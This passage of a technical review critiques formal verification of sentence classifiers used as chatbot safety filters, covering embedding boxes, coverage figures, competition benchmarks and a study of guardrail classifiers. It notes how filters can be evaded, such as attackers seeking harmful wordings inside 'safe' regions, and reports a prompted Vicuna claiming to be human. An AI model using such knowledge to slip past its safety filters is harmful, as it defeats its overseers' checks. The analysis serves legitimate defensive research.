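| R-U-A-Robot | PGD in boxes | 15.92% | 19.00% |
| R-U-A-Robot | PGD in boxes, after filtering | 21.89% | 21.65% |
| Medical | Ordinary | 58.71% | 58.82% |
| Medical | PGD in boxes | 70.61% | 70.05% |
| Medical | PGD in boxes, after filtering | 73.47% | 70.60% |

The two percentages in each row are nearly equal, as expected if each box holds its own variants and few others. Proving 70% of the boxes would then cover about 70% of the variants. New sentences would fall outside the boxes more often.

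The filtered rows exclude variants whose cosine similarity to the original is 0.6 or less, which leaves 96.2% of the Medical variants to define the boxes. If the proved boxes held only their own variants, they would cover 73.47% × 96.2% = 70.7% of the full set, close to the reported 70.6%. On R-U-A-Robot, the reported coverage is somewhat higher than this calculation gives, probably because boxes around similar questions overlap.

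Casadio and colleagues are surprised that filtering increases coverage even though it shrinks the boxes. They suggest that the boxes' greater precision outweighs their loss of volume. A simpler explanation is that Marabou proved more boxes after filtering, and each additional box added its own variants to the coverage. The 70.6% for Medical is therefore weak evidence about sentences that nobody has generated yet.

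Sentences that people wrote independently would be a better test. Both datasets have positive test sentences that were not used to draw the boxes, but Casadio and colleagues do not report how many of them fall inside. Even that count might overstate the method's coverage on R-U-A-Robot, because the dataset's compilers generated part of it from a grammar template, and sentences from the same template can be very similar.

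### Why not simply run the sentences?

This raises an objection to the whole approach. If a proved box contains only sentences from a finite list, the proof adds nothing to a check of that list. A word-variant box comes from seven sentences, and running them through the system takes a moment, needs no verifier, and tests the encoder as well as the classifier. The same is true of all 144,500 generated variants.

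In the ANTONIO paper, Casadio and colleagues similarly argue that ε-balls small enough to verify are unlikely to contain unseen sentences, so proofs about them give no more assurance than measuring accuracy. They propose using larger regions around several related sentences instead. The same objection applies to those regions unless they contain sentences beyond the ones used to draw them.

Users will type sentences that no test list contains. If the vector of such a sentence falls in a proved box, the classifier will flag it, even though no one thought of that wording. Ordinary testing can support only a statistical claim about new sentences. If a system makes no mistakes on 2,000 randomly chosen identity questions, one can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 3/2,000, or 0.15%. That holds only if future questions resemble the sample, and someone searching for a wording that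 the filter misses will not choose questions at random. No such wording has a vector inside a proved box.

The reply is sound, but its strength depends on how many future questions will fall inside proved boxes. Typing errors and small word edits are a poor test of this because they are the easiest variants to list and run in advance. Free rewordings by many different people are much harder to list, so the case for a proof would be strongest if they often fell inside the boxes. The published coverage figures do not measure how often they do.

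Running the classifier on the variants is also a quick way to find boxes that no verifier can prove. Every variant used to draw a box lies inside it, so one misclassified variant makes the claim about the box false. The baseline R-U-A-Robot classifier missed 28% of the variants of test sentences. If it missed the same share of the training variants, and the misses were independent, only about 0.5% of boxes with 16 variants would contain no misses. Misses tend to cluster around difficult questions, so the real share should be higher, but Marabou proved only 2.56% of these boxes.

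Many failed proofs may therefore reflect real sentences that the classifier gets wrong, as well as parts of a box that contain no sentences. It would make sense to test the classifier on the variants first and send the verifier only the boxes that pass. A counterexample would then be an error that testing the listed variants had missed.

### safeNLP in the verification competitions

The safeNLP benchmark lets the wider verification community test its tools on these boxes. It has one network for R-U-A-Robot and one for Medical, both the same shape as the baseline classifier. Casadio and three colleagues trained them with PGD inside boxes around character, word and Vicuna variants. They then drew 1,080 problems at random, as Kaulen and colleagues report. In each problem, the tool must determine whether one of the networks assigns the positive class to every point in one box. At 20 seconds per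 problem, the total is exactly six hours, the competition's limit for a benchmark.

All seven tools in the final 2025 ranking entered safeNLP. In order of overall place, they were αβ-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT, CORA, NNV, nnenum and SobolBox. All except SobolBox can produce proofs. SobolBox searches for counterexamples by sampling and optimisation, and its developer describes its claims that a property holds as high-confidence but unsound.

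The 2026 competition ranked 13 tools, and its organisers checked counterexamples more strictly than before. Earlier editions allowed a counterexample to violate the stated bounds by a small tolerance, which in effect enlarged the region. Ladner and colleagues explain that one tool could therefore correctly prove a claim while another received credit for a point just outside the original region. Since 2026, the point must lie strictly within the stated bounds. If the network's output misses the failure condition by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still receives full points, but the result cannot count as evidence against another tool's proof.

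The 2024 study's results can be used to estimate how many of the 1,080 problems have a proof and how many have a counterexample. Marabou proved 15.92% of the study's R-U-A-Robot boxes and 70.61% of its Medical boxes after the same kind of training. There are about three times as many R-U-A-Robot boxes, so the combined rate is around 30%. A random draw of 1,080 would then include a little over 300 provable boxes, or more if Marabou ran out of time on some.

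A tool can score high on safeNLP without a high proof rate, because the competition awards 10 points for a valid counterexample, the same as for a correct proof. If about 70% of the boxes contain a counterexample, a tool could earn about 70% of the points without proving anything. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer, so guessing that the remaining boxes are safe would be risky.

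If a tool settles every problem, a low proof rate is not due to loose bounds or lack of time. Each unproved box contains a point that the network misclassifies, so raising the rate requires changing the classifier or the boxes, not the verifier. For example, filtering the variants by cosine similarity before drawing the boxes and training on them raised Marabou's proof rate from 15.92% to 21.89% on R-U-A-Robot and from 70.61% to 73.47% on Medical.

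## Sentences of the wrong class inside a verified region

A verified region is useful only if the sentences inside it belong to the class the classifier gives them. The verifier cannot check this, because it takes its specification, a region and a class, as given. Casadio and colleagues argue that the specification is more likely to be wrong here than in many other areas of verification, because it depends on how researchers generate, alter and encode sentences.

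### A correct proof of the wrong claim

One query in the robot dataset is "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" Vicuna rephrased it as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which still mentions enjoying conversation but no longer asks whether the listener is human. If the embeddings of both sentences lie in a region where a verifier has proved that the classifier always outputs positive, the classifier will label both sentences positive and be wrong about the second. The proof is still valid, because it covers only the classifier's output and not what the sentences mean.

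Casadio and colleagues identify two causes of such errors. The encoder may place sentences with different meanings close together, so a box around one also contains the other. The method that generates variants may also change a sentence's meaning, so researchers draw the box around a sentence of the wrong class.

The Vicuna example is introduced as a fault of the encoder. But if the rewording is one of the variants used to draw the box, it lies inside by construction, however good the encoder is. A better encoder could even make the box worse, because it would place the rewording further from the original and the box would have to extend further to contain both.

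A bad variant can also bring other sentences into the box. Suppose the valid variants of a question range from 0.17 to 0.24 in one coordinate, and a rewording with a different meaning lies at 0.40. Including that rewording extends the box to 0.40, so harmless sentences at 0.30 or 0.35 may fall inside it too.

### Counting regions with errors

Embedding error is the share of regions that contain the vector of at least one sentence of the wrong class. Take regions S₁, …, S_l for class c, and a set V of vectors from sentences outside class c. Let e_i be 1 if S_i contains at least one vector in V, and 0 otherwise. Then

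F = (e₁ + … + e_l) / l.

A region with several sentences of the wrong class counts only once, so Casadio and colleagues also report the share of V that lies in at least one region, which they call false positives.

For V, they use negative sentences altered by typing errors, word edits or Vicuna rewording, 40,270 in total for R-U-A-Robot and 12,709 for Medical. The table shows the R-U-A-Robot results, with Marabou as the verifier. "Filtered" boxes enclose only variants above the cosine threshold of 0.6.

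| Encoder | Training | Filtered | Regions proved | Positive variants in proved regions | Regions with an error | Negative variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | Ordinary | yes | 2.56% | 2.85% | 1 | 27 |
| Sentence-BERT | PGD in boxes | no | 15.92% | 19.00% | 1 | 72 |
| Sentence-BERT | PGD in boxes | yes | 21.89% | 21.65% | 3 | 101 |
| S-GPT 1.3B | Ordinary | yes | 0.34% | 0.29% | 0 | 0 |
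| S-GPT 1.3B | PGD in boxes | yes | 11.27% | 12.80% | 2 | 27 |
| S-GPT 2.7B | Ordinary | yes | 0.35% | 0.42% | 0 | 0 |
| S-GPT 2.7B | PGD in boxes | yes | 11.63% | 13.52% | 1 | 18 |

On Medical, no negative variant fell inside a proved region with any encoder. After PGD training and filtering, Marabou proved 20.19% of the Medical regions with the smaller S-GPT encoder and 24.92% with the larger one, far below the 73.47% with Sentence-BERT. The proved regions contained 20.17% of the positive variants with the smaller S-GPT encoder and 25.48% with the larger one.

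Errors therefore occurred in five of the 14 combinations of dataset, encoder, training and filtering (the study reports five of 12). Casadio and colleagues conclude that the problem is real but not severe, because it affects at most 0.09% of regions, and developers could in theory remove those.

That percentage is three regions divided by all 3,400. According to the row labels in the journal version by Casadio and colleagues, the first and third Sentence-BERT classifiers in the table share the same boxes, yet one has a single error and the other has three. The counts can differ only if they are limited to the boxes that Marabou proved for each classifier. Dividing by the number of proved boxes raises the rate to 0.40% (3 of about 744) after PGD training and to 1.1% (1 of about 87) after ordinary training, which are both still low. The zeros for S-GPT with ordinary training mean little, because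 Marabou proved only about 12 boxes in each case.

Counting each region once also hides how many sentences of the wrong class it contains. With PGD training and no filtering, all 72 negative variants were in one box. Each sentence has at most 16 variants, so the 72 came from at least five negative sentences.

The published examples include "You a chump", a variant of the negative sentence "Are you a chump?", and a variant of "Are you a liar". Both original questions differ from "Are you a robot?" only in the noun. Random deletion may contribute to the problem because it can turn "Are you a robot?" into "Are you a?", which could stretch the box towards any question that starts with those words.

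Some of the errors may instead come from the labels. The negative training set contains "are robot you you a", which the dataset's compilers labeled negative because it is ungrammatical. Swapping words in a real identity question can produce almost the same string, and the box around that question is meant to include such strings.

### Why the count is so low

The count leaves out many faulty boxes, because the verifier can prove a box that contains negative sentences only if the classifier gets every one of them wrong. With an accurate classifier, the count would stay near zero even if the encoder often placed the two classes together. Counting errors in all 3,400 boxes, proved or not, would test the encoder better.

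The count also depends on which sentences are in the test set. The number of negative vectors, 40,270, equals the number of generated variants, so the set appears to leave out the original negative sentences. It also contains no variants of positive sentences, even those whose meaning has changed. The rewording about enjoying conversation came from a positive sentence and keeps the positive label, so if its vector lies in a verified region, it raises generalisability and does not affect embedding error.

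Casadio and colleagues say that embedding error measures the effects of both causes together. In their experiment, it detects a bad rewording only indirectly, when the rewording enlarges a box enough to include a variant of a negative sentence.

### Rewordings that change the class

A separate human check gives a better idea of how often variants change class. Two annotators reviewed the same 290 pairs of an original sentence and a variant, 160 from R-U-A-Robot and 130 from Medical. The sample had ten pairs for each kind of typing error or word edit and 50 Vicuna rewordings per dataset. The annotators rated similarity of meaning from 1 to 4 and grammar from 1 to 3, and judged whether the variant's positive label was correct. The table shows their label judgements, with the first annotator's figure first.

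| Dataset | Variants | Pairs | Label correct | Label incorrect | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-U-A-Robot | Typing errors and word edits | 110 | 88% / 85% | 1% / 5% | 11% / 10% |
| R-U-A-Robot | Vicuna rewordings | 50 | 78% / 70% | 20% / 24% | 2% / 6% |
| Medical | Typing errors and word edits | 80 | 90% / 98% | 0% / 0% | 10% / 3% |
| Medical | Vicuna rewordings | 50 | 88% / 74% | 4% / 0% | 8% / 26% |

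Each rewording figure rests on only 50 pairs. For the 78%, sampling error alone gives a 95% confidence interval of about 65% to 87%.

The annotators also disagreed about individual pairs. Casadio and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the ratings are identical. The coefficient was 0.29 for labels, which they class as below satisfactory, and 0.43 for grammar. Agreement on similarity of meaning was moderate, with a confidence interval of 0.56 to 0.69.

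The coefficient of 0.29 probably overstates the disagreement. The annotators recorded "correct" as 1, "incorrect" as 2 and "unsure" as 3, and the coefficient treats these codes as points on a scale, so a disagreement between "correct" and "unsure" counts as larger than one between "correct" and "incorrect". The coefficient also tends to be low when most ratings are the same, as they were here. Even so, two people often disagreed about which variants still belonged to the positive class, so the dataset's labels are not a precise standard for measuring errors.

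Sentences with similar meanings can belong to different classes. One original sentence is about whether a computer's ability to feel emotions would "make you a computer or an actual human", which Vicuna rephrased as "make it a machine or a person". Both annotators rated the two as similar in meaning but judged that the label had changed, because replacing "you" with "it" turns a question about the chatbot into a general one. The original sentence's class is unclear, because the annotators were checking a positive label but Casadio and colleagues also list this pair among the negative examples found in faulty regions.

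Vicuna's errors on medical queries are of several kinds:

- **Taking an idiom literally.** "Where did my period go??" became "I seem to have misplaced my period", followed by a request for help in finding it.
- **Adding content.** A question about headaches after eating too little gained an explanation about low blood sugar.
- **Changing the style.** "Hair loss!" became "Baldness is upon thee!"

The last example is odd but arguably still medical, so a strange rewording does not always have the wrong class.

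The human check suggests that many boxes contain a sentence of the wrong class from the start. The R-U-A-Robot boxes use an average of about 4.2 Vicuna rewordings per original. If 20% of rewordings change class, as the first annotator judged, and the changes are independent, 59% of boxes with four rewordings would include at least one such sentence (1 − 0.8⁴). With the second annotator's figure of 24%, the share would be 67%. The true share is probably lower, because bad rewordings tend to come from the same difficult originals, and filtering may remove some of them. But the share could still be hundreds of times the reported embedding error of at most 0.09%.

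### Filtering by cosine similarity

Casadio and colleagues use the cosine threshold to remove bad variants before they draw the boxes and train on them. With Sentence-BERT on R-U-A-Robot, filtering raises the share of proved boxes. The number of proved boxes with an error also rises, from one to three, and the number of negative variants inside them rises from 72 to 101. These counts are too small to show that filtering makes errors more common, particularly since Marabou proved more boxes after filtering, but they also give no sign that it makes errors rarer.

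The filter uses the encoder's own distances, so it cannot independently check the encoder. If the encoder wrongly places a harmless sentence next to an identity question, their cosine similarity is high and the sentence passes. If it wrongly places a valid variant far away, the filter removes that variant. The remaining sentences therefore appear similar even when the encoder has misplaced them.

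On R-U-A-Robot, the filter removes 12% of the misspelled positive sentences, or 1,757 variants. Annotators found incorrect labels on only 1% to 5% of the typing errors and word edits, so many of the removed sentences are probably real identity questions. Removing them makes the boxes smaller and easier to verify, but the proofs may no longer cover the misspellings that the encoder handles worst.

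The overall rates look more reassuring for Vicuna's rewordings of positive R-U-A-Robot sentences. The filter removes 33% of them, and the annotators rejected or doubted 22% and 30%. On Medical, the filter removes only 8%, while the annotators rejected or doubted 12% and 26%. These totals don't show whether the filter and the annotators rejected the same sentences. Running the filter on the 290 annotated pairs would show how many of the bad ones it catches.

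A second encoder would be a more independent check, though it could share some of the first one's weaknesses, such as insensitivity to negation. It would also need its own threshold, since cosine similarities from different encoders are not directly comparable.

Casadio and colleagues also compare the wording with ROUGE-N, which measures how many words, or sequences of N words, two texts share. ROUGE precision divides the shared part by the length of the variant, and ROUGE recall divides it by the length of the original. A good variant can score low because a paraphrase may use entirely different words, and a bad one can score high because replacing "you" with "it" changes only one word.

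Casadio and colleagues' ROUGE scores before and after filtering are inconsistent. On R-U-A-Robot, average single-word recall is 0.281 for all of Vicuna's rewordings and 0.635 for those that pass the Sentence-BERT filter. But 67% of the rewordings pass, so the average for all of them should be at least 0.67 × 0.635 = 0.43, even if the removed ones shared no words with their originals. The Medical scores have the same problem. Casadio and colleagues infer from the scores that the filter mainly removes rewordings that are short or contain invented details. Without an explanation of how they averaged the scores, the scores cannot support that conclusion.

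### Precision and recall with different encoders

Embedding error covers only the proved regions, while precision and recall describe the whole classifier. Precision is TP / (TP + FP), and recall, the share of positive queries that the classifier flags, is TP / (TP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. A footnote in the study swaps the two formulas, but the study's discussion uses the standard meanings.

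The table shows results on the original test sentences. The trained classifiers use unfiltered boxes. For the last row, Casadio and colleagues prompted Vicuna to give a fixed reply to any identity question or medical query, instead of using a separate classifier.

| System | R-U-A-Robot: precision | R-U-A-Robot: recall | Medical: precision | Medical: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT, ordinary training | 95.68% | 91.29% | 95.23% | 93.25% |
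| Sentence-BERT, PGD in boxes | 84.97% | 98.63% | 93.35% | 97.36% |
| S-GPT 1.3B, ordinary training | 96.20% | 87.25% | 91.93% | 88.11% |
| S-GPT 1.3B, PGD in boxes | 63.03% | 99.80% | 84.41% | 96.27% |
| S-GPT 2.7B, ordinary training | 96.74% | 87.29% | 93.25% | 89.29% |
| S-GPT 2.7B, PGD in boxes | 60.18% | 99.80% | 86.03% | 96.56% |
| Vicuna with a prompt | 51.67% | 58.35% | 58.95% | 70.22% |

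The larger S-GPT encoders have no clear advantage over Sentence-BERT. On Medical, Sentence-BERT has higher precision and recall than either S-GPT encoder under the same training. On R-U-A-Robot, PGD training with S-GPT gives recall about one percentage point higher than Sentence-BERT's, but precision more than 20 points lower. Filtering the variants raises this precision by at most three points.

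One possible reason is that the S-GPT boxes contain many negative sentences. PGD training would then teach the classifier to flag those sentences too. Embedding error would miss most of this if the boxes remained unverified.

Casadio and colleagues advise against using the PGD-trained S-GPT 2.7B classifier for verification because of its low precision. They suggest ordinary training with either S-GPT 2.7B or Sentence-BERT, since both give a precision above 95%. But Marabou verified fewer than 3% of the boxes for either classifier, which would leave very little verified behaviour to rely on.

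Vicuna's precision on R-U-A-Robot is barely above the 50% that random flagging would give on a balanced test set. At least five times, it claimed to be human without any disclaimer. Technical errors left about 40% of its answers missing. On some medical queries, it gave the required refusal and then offered medical advice. Vicuna dates from 2023 and is far weaker than current chatbots, so these results do not show that a prompted model would be a poor filter today.

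### When the verified class is "dangerous" or "safe"

If a sentence of the wrong class is embedded inside a verified region, the classifier will always misclassify it, because the proof guarantees that the classifier assigns the region's class to every point in it. The harm depends on the class.

If the verified class is "dangerous", a harmless sentence inside the region causes a false alarm, which is usually the less serious mistake for this kind of filter. Few false alarms seem to come from the proved regions. After PGD training with unfiltered Sentence-BERT boxes, the classifier has 81.25% precision and 94.66% recall on variants of test sentences, so it flags about 22% of negative variants if the classes are balanced. Only 0.18% of the negative variants used to measure embedding error fell in proved regions.

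A failed proof can also be misleading if the "dangerous" region contains harmless sentences. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins and Ekka, 2026) tests three classifiers that screen for harmful content, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. It draws boxes around the classifiers' internal representations of known harmful prompts. The verifier found a counterexample, meaning a point classified as safe, for every box configuration, and the paper interprets these results as safety holes. But if a box also contains a harmless prompt, a classifier that correctly labels it safe will produce a counterexample. A counterexample is a safety hole only if the representation of a harmful prompt can fall in that part of the box.

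If the verified class is "safe", a dangerous sentence inside the region is certain to pass the filter, and developers may trust the result more because of the proof. The risk is greatest if the system skips other checks for sentences inside a "safe" region, since an attacker could then search for harmful wordings whose vectors fall there.

Even finding no errors on the Medical dataset would be weak evidence for this use. The 12,709 negative variants came from about 1,050 original sentences. If those sentences were a random sample of future negative queries, one could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such queries had a variant in a proved region. An attacker's queries would not be a random sample, so this bound would not apply to them.

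## What a proof about vectors does and does not say about text

Even if every sentence in a verified region has the right label, the proof may cover few of the sentences that users actually type. Casadio and colleagues call the mismatch between regions of vectors and the sentences they are meant to represent the "embedding gap". It has four parts:

1. Almost no vector in a region comes from a sentence.
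2. Different sentences can have the same vector, or nearly the same one.
3. The encoder has no inverse, so nobody can list the sentences in a region.
4. A small edit to a sentence can move its vector out of the region.

### Sentences as scattered points

The encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 processes at most 256 tokens. With a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, the size that BERT uses, this allows more than 10¹¹⁰⁰ different inputs. Because this number is finite, the embeddings of all possible inputs together have zero volume. A box with positive volume contains infinitely many vectors, and the probability that one chosen at random is the embedding of a text is zero.

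Most points in an image space don't correspond to a digital image either, although Casadio and colleagues write that every point corresponds to a valid image. If each pixel has 256 possible brightness levels, the number of images is finite. But these images form a regular grid, so rounding each pixel to the nearest level turns any point into an image that looks the same. Sentence vectors have no such grid, and the nearest sentence to a given vector may be far away or mean something else.

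Different texts can also share a vector. Casadio and colleagues exclude changes of letter case from their edits because these do not affect the vector, so "Are you a robot?" and "ARE YOU A ROBOT?" have the same one. Averaging the token vectors can also give different texts the same vector. For example, a text with token vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and a text with token vectors (0, 1) and (0, −1) both average to (0, 0). *Why Mean Pooling Works* (Hara, Kurita and colleagues, 2026) measures how often averaging erases such differences in practice. It finds that modern text encoders are robust to the problem because the token vectors within each text lie close together.

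*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that exact collisions do not occur in decoder-only language models, the family that includes GPT-2 and Llama. These models read text from left to right, so the vector of the last token depends on the whole input. For two fixed inputs, the squared distance between their last-token vectors is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the network's weights. Such a function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Some choice of weights separates the two inputs, which rules out the first case, so random initial weights avoid a collision with probability 1. The paper also proves that training by gradient descent preserves this property, and it reports no collisions among about 5 billion pairs of prompts.

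The theorem does not cover an encoder that reads in both directions, averages its token vectors and reduces the result to 30 coordinates. In computer arithmetic, this reduction forces some different inputs to share the same vector, because thirty 32-bit numbers can represent at most 2⁹⁶⁰ vectors, or about 10²⁸⁹. There are far more possible inputs than that, though most of them are gibberish.

Near-collisions between embeddings matter more in practice than exact collisions. A box around one sentence's embedding can contain the embedding of a sentence from a different class, such as its negation, even when the classifier can tell the two apart.

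A developer can run the encoder to check whether a box contains a given sentence, but the only sure way to list all the sentences in the box is to try every possible input. The developer therefore cannot inspect the full set of sentences that a certificate covers.

### The missing premise

Let R be the region, c its class and A(s) the set of acceptable rewordings of a sentence s. Writing N(x) = c to mean that the classifier assigns class c to x, the verifier proves:

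for all x ∈ R, N(x) = c.

The developer wants to know something else:

for all s′ ∈ A(s), N(E(s′)) = c.

The first statement implies the second only if this premise also holds:

for all s′ ∈ A(s), E(s′) ∈ R.

The verifier cannot check whether the embeddings of rewordings fall inside R, because it has no access to the encoder or the sentences. If a rewording's embedding falls outside R, the classifier may still label it correctly, but the proof gives no reason to expect that.

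"Acceptable rewording" also has no exact definition, and human annotators in the study by Casadio and colleagues often disagreed about which variants kept their class. So any evidence for the premise must be about a more precise substitute for A(s).

One substitute is a finite list of rewordings, but developers can simply run the whole system on such a list, without a proof.

Researchers can draw a random sample of rewordings from a source such as users or a text generator. If all n sampled rewordings fall in the verified region R, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/n of the source's rewordings fall outside it. Classifying the same n sentences correctly would give the same bound on the error rate without a proof. With a proof, however, developers can reuse the sample after retraining the classifier N, because whether a vector lies in R does not depend on N. If they verify R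 again for the retrained classifier, the bound still holds.

A simple calculation shows how many rewordings a box needs. Suppose n vectors define the box and a new rewording comes from the same source. In any one coordinate, the new value is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 values. It lies outside the box if it is the lowest or the highest, which has a probability of 2/(n + 1), ignoring ties. With m coordinates, the expected number in which the new vector lies outside is

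2m / (n + 1).

If a box is drawn around n vectors with m coordinates, a new vector from the same distribution will fall outside the box's range on an average of 2m/(n + 1) coordinates. For 17 vectors with 30 coordinates, this is 3.3, and a single coordinate is enough to put the vector outside the box. The actual chance of falling inside depends on how strongly the coordinates are correlated, and a vector outside its own question's box may still fall inside another question's. But the formula guarantees average coverage of 95% only when 2m/(n + 1) is at most 0.05, which takes about 1,200 rewordings of each sentence. Casadio and colleagues use at most 16 variants. A box around 1,200 would be wider and probably much harder to verify.

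### Bounds on the encoder's response to edits

A mathematical bound on the encoder could prove the premise for a precisely defined set of edits. The usual measure of edits is Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. "Robot" and "ronot" are one edit apart. Suppose that a constant K satisfies

‖E(s) − E(s′)‖ ≤ K · d(s, s′)

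for all texts s and s′, where d is the Levenshtein distance. Such a K is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the output can change. If R contains a ball of radius r around E(s), then every text within r/K edits of s has its vector in R, and the proof about vectors becomes a proof about text.

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, derived a bound of this kind for a whole classifier. Their method, LipsLev, works on convolutional networks, which slide small filters along the text. It bounds how much each layer can amplify a difference between two sequences, even sequences of different lengths, and multiplies these bounds to get a constant G for the full network. If the correct class leads by a margin g, no change of up to g/G edits, rounded down, can change the predicted class. With G = 1 and a margin of 2.6, the certificate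 covers two edits.

On AG-News, a collection of news items, LipsLev certified correct answers for 38.80% of test texts against any one edit and 13.93% against any two. Testing every possible one-edit variant, up to 85,686 per text, showed that 62.07% of the texts were robust to one edit. LipsLev therefore failed to certify more than a third of the robust texts, but it took about 0.01 seconds per text, while exhaustive testing took 29 seconds.

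LipsLev also requires a less accurate classifier. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, ordinary training gave 86% to 89% accuracy on validation texts, but the Lipschitz constants were between 129 and 2,850 and LipsLev certified nothing. Forcing the constant down to 1 reduced accuracy to between 63% and 67%. Always giving the same answer would score about 56%.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues list three obstacles to extending LipsLev to transformers. Tokenizers group characters in ways that are hard to bound, transformers that read single characters perform poorly, and attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over unrestricted continuous inputs. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) uses LipsLev to illustrate certification for language models.

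For all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a finite constant K must exist because its vectors are at most 2 apart and any two different texts are at least one edit apart. K = 2 therefore always works, but it is too loose to be useful.

The experiments described earlier show that the best possible constant isn't much smaller. About 12% of the typing errors in positive R-U-A-Robot sentences lowered the cosine with the original to 0.6 or less, a distance of at least 0.89. Each of these errors is at most two Levenshtein edits (swapping two letters counts as two), so K must be at least 0.45. K could be no more than 0.05 if every one-edit variant is to stay inside a ball of radius 0.05. The reduction to 30 coordinates shortens some distances, but it would have to shorten the worst ones to about a ninth of their length.

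Even a perfect bound for the whole space would be too large for the regions in the study, because the encoder moves some sentences a long way after one typing error. A separate bound for each sentence could still help, since some sentences are much more stable than others. But computing one means passing a set of edited texts through the transformer, and that requires verifying attention, which is difficult.

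Certificates stated directly on text don't need a premise about how embeddings relate to text. *CERT-ED* (2024) uses randomised smoothing to guarantee that a smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every text within r edits of the input. Its worst case is r substitutions, because each one counts as both a deletion and an insertion.

### When a counterexample has no sentence

A failed proof is just as hard to interpret. A counterexample x* disproves the claim about the region, but the system makes a real mistake only if the classifier mislabels the vector of an acceptable rewording.

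That rewording does not need to have exactly the vector x*. The classifier's scores change continuously, so unless x* lies on the decision boundary, the classifier also misclassifies the points around it. These points fill a region with positive volume, and one sentence vector in that region would be enough. But a verifier stops at any failing point, whether or not there is a sentence nearby. Such a point may lie in a corner that mixes the coordinates of several variants.

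If the proof fails at a point x* in the region, there are three possible explanations. The classifier may misclassify a real rewording whose embedding lies near x*. The only sentences that embed there may belong to the other class, in which case the classifier is right and the region should not have included them. Or no text may embed there at all.

### A study of guardrail classifiers

The 2026 study by Kezins and Ekka shows why this distinction matters. In each of their three guardrail classifiers (BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B), a transformer turns an exchange between a user and a chatbot into a vector x, and a final layer, the head, computes a harmfulness score σ(w·x + b). The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number into a score between 0 and 1. The classifier flags the exchange if the score exceeds a threshold τ.

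Verification covers only the head and needs no search. The score σ(w·x + b) increases with w·x, so the lowest score in a box occurs where w·x is lowest. That point takes the lower bound of each coordinate with a positive weight and the upper bound of each with a negative weight. Suppose the weights are 2 and −1, b is 0.5, and the box runs from 0.1 to 0.4 in the first coordinate and from 0.2 to 0.6 in the second. The minimum of w·x + b is 2 × 0.1 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.1, so the lowest score is 0.52. The box therefore passes at a threshold of 0.48 and fails at 0.80.

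This space differs from a frozen sentence-embedding space in several ways:

| | Sentence-BERT experiments | Guardrail study |
|---|---|---|
| Training of the encoder | On sentence pairs, separately from the classifier | Together with the head, on harmful and harmless examples |
| Vector | Average over all tokens, reduced to 30 coordinates | One token's vector, with hundreds or thousands of coordinates |
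| Part verified | A layer of 128 ReLU units and an output layer | One linear layer and the sigmoid |
| Regions | Mostly one box per sentence and its variants | One or more boxes around known harmful prompts |

Training the encoder on the class labels should bring harmful prompts closer together, which makes a region of "harm" more plausible. But the specification then depends partly on the model being tested. If the encoder places a harmful prompt among harmless ones, the box around the harmful prompts expands to include those harmless ones too. Retraining the classifier also moves every vector, so researchers have to redraw the regions. With a frozen encoder, they can use the same regions for any number of classifiers.

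Kezins and Ekka drew their boxes around 10,000 harmful records from ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset of toxic statements. They tried one box around all the records and several boxes around clusters of them, with two thresholds for each model. One threshold balanced misses against false alarms, and the other was low enough to catch all 100 harmful test prompts. Every configuration produced a counterexample.

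They ran the classifiers on the records that defined the boxes, rather than converting any counterexample into text, and found harmful prompts with very low scores. The lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, below even the lower thresholds of 0.13, 0.15 and 0.80. One published example is a list of demeaning statements about women.

Each single box contains all 10,000 records, including the prompts that the classifier misses, so verification was bound to fail. The misses are real, but running the classifier on the records was enough to find them, and the verification added nothing. The evidence is weaker with several boxes, because the clustering method, HDBSCAN, can leave unusual points outside every cluster, and Kezins and Ekka do not say whether the missed prompts lie in any of the boxes. They conclude that the counterexamples are not just a product of loose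 boxes, but they have shown this only for the single boxes.

Their coverage test also bears on the missing premise. A box around 9,900 harmful records contained 83% of 100 new harmful records with GPT-2, but only 23% with Llama. Kezins and Ekka attribute the low figure to Llama's representations of harm being widely dispersed, but the number of coordinates may explain most of it. The standard GPT-2 has 768 coordinates. By the formula above, a new record should have an average of 0.16 coordinates outside the box, so average coverage should be at least 84%. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates, so the average rises to 0.83 and the minimum coverage falls to 17%. These figures are approximate because the rotation was fitted to the same records, but both observed results are close to them.

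Kezins and Ekka also modelled the harmful vectors with Gaussian mixtures, which are sums of bell-shaped distributions. The head's linear step turns each multidimensional Gaussian into a one-dimensional Gaussian over z, so the probability that z exceeds the threshold has an exact formula.

| Model | Certified probability, balanced threshold | Certified probability, lower threshold | Harmful test prompts caught, balanced threshold |
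|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 55% | 100% | 86% |
| GPT-2 | 90% | 98% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 80% | 100% |

The certified probabilities describe random points from the fitted distribution, not prompts. For BERT, the certified probability is 100% at the lower threshold of 0.13, although at least one of the prompts used to fit the distribution scored 0.070. At the balanced threshold, the certified probability is only 55%, although BERT caught 86% of test prompts. Counting how many of the 10,000 harmful records exceed the threshold would be a simpler estimate and would not depend on the shape of the distribution.

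### Recovering text from vectors

Kezins and Ekka say that turning a counterexample back into a prompt is "fundamentally impossible" because the vector compresses the whole text. Research on embedding inversion, which tries to reconstruct a text from its vector, shows that compression is not the main problem.

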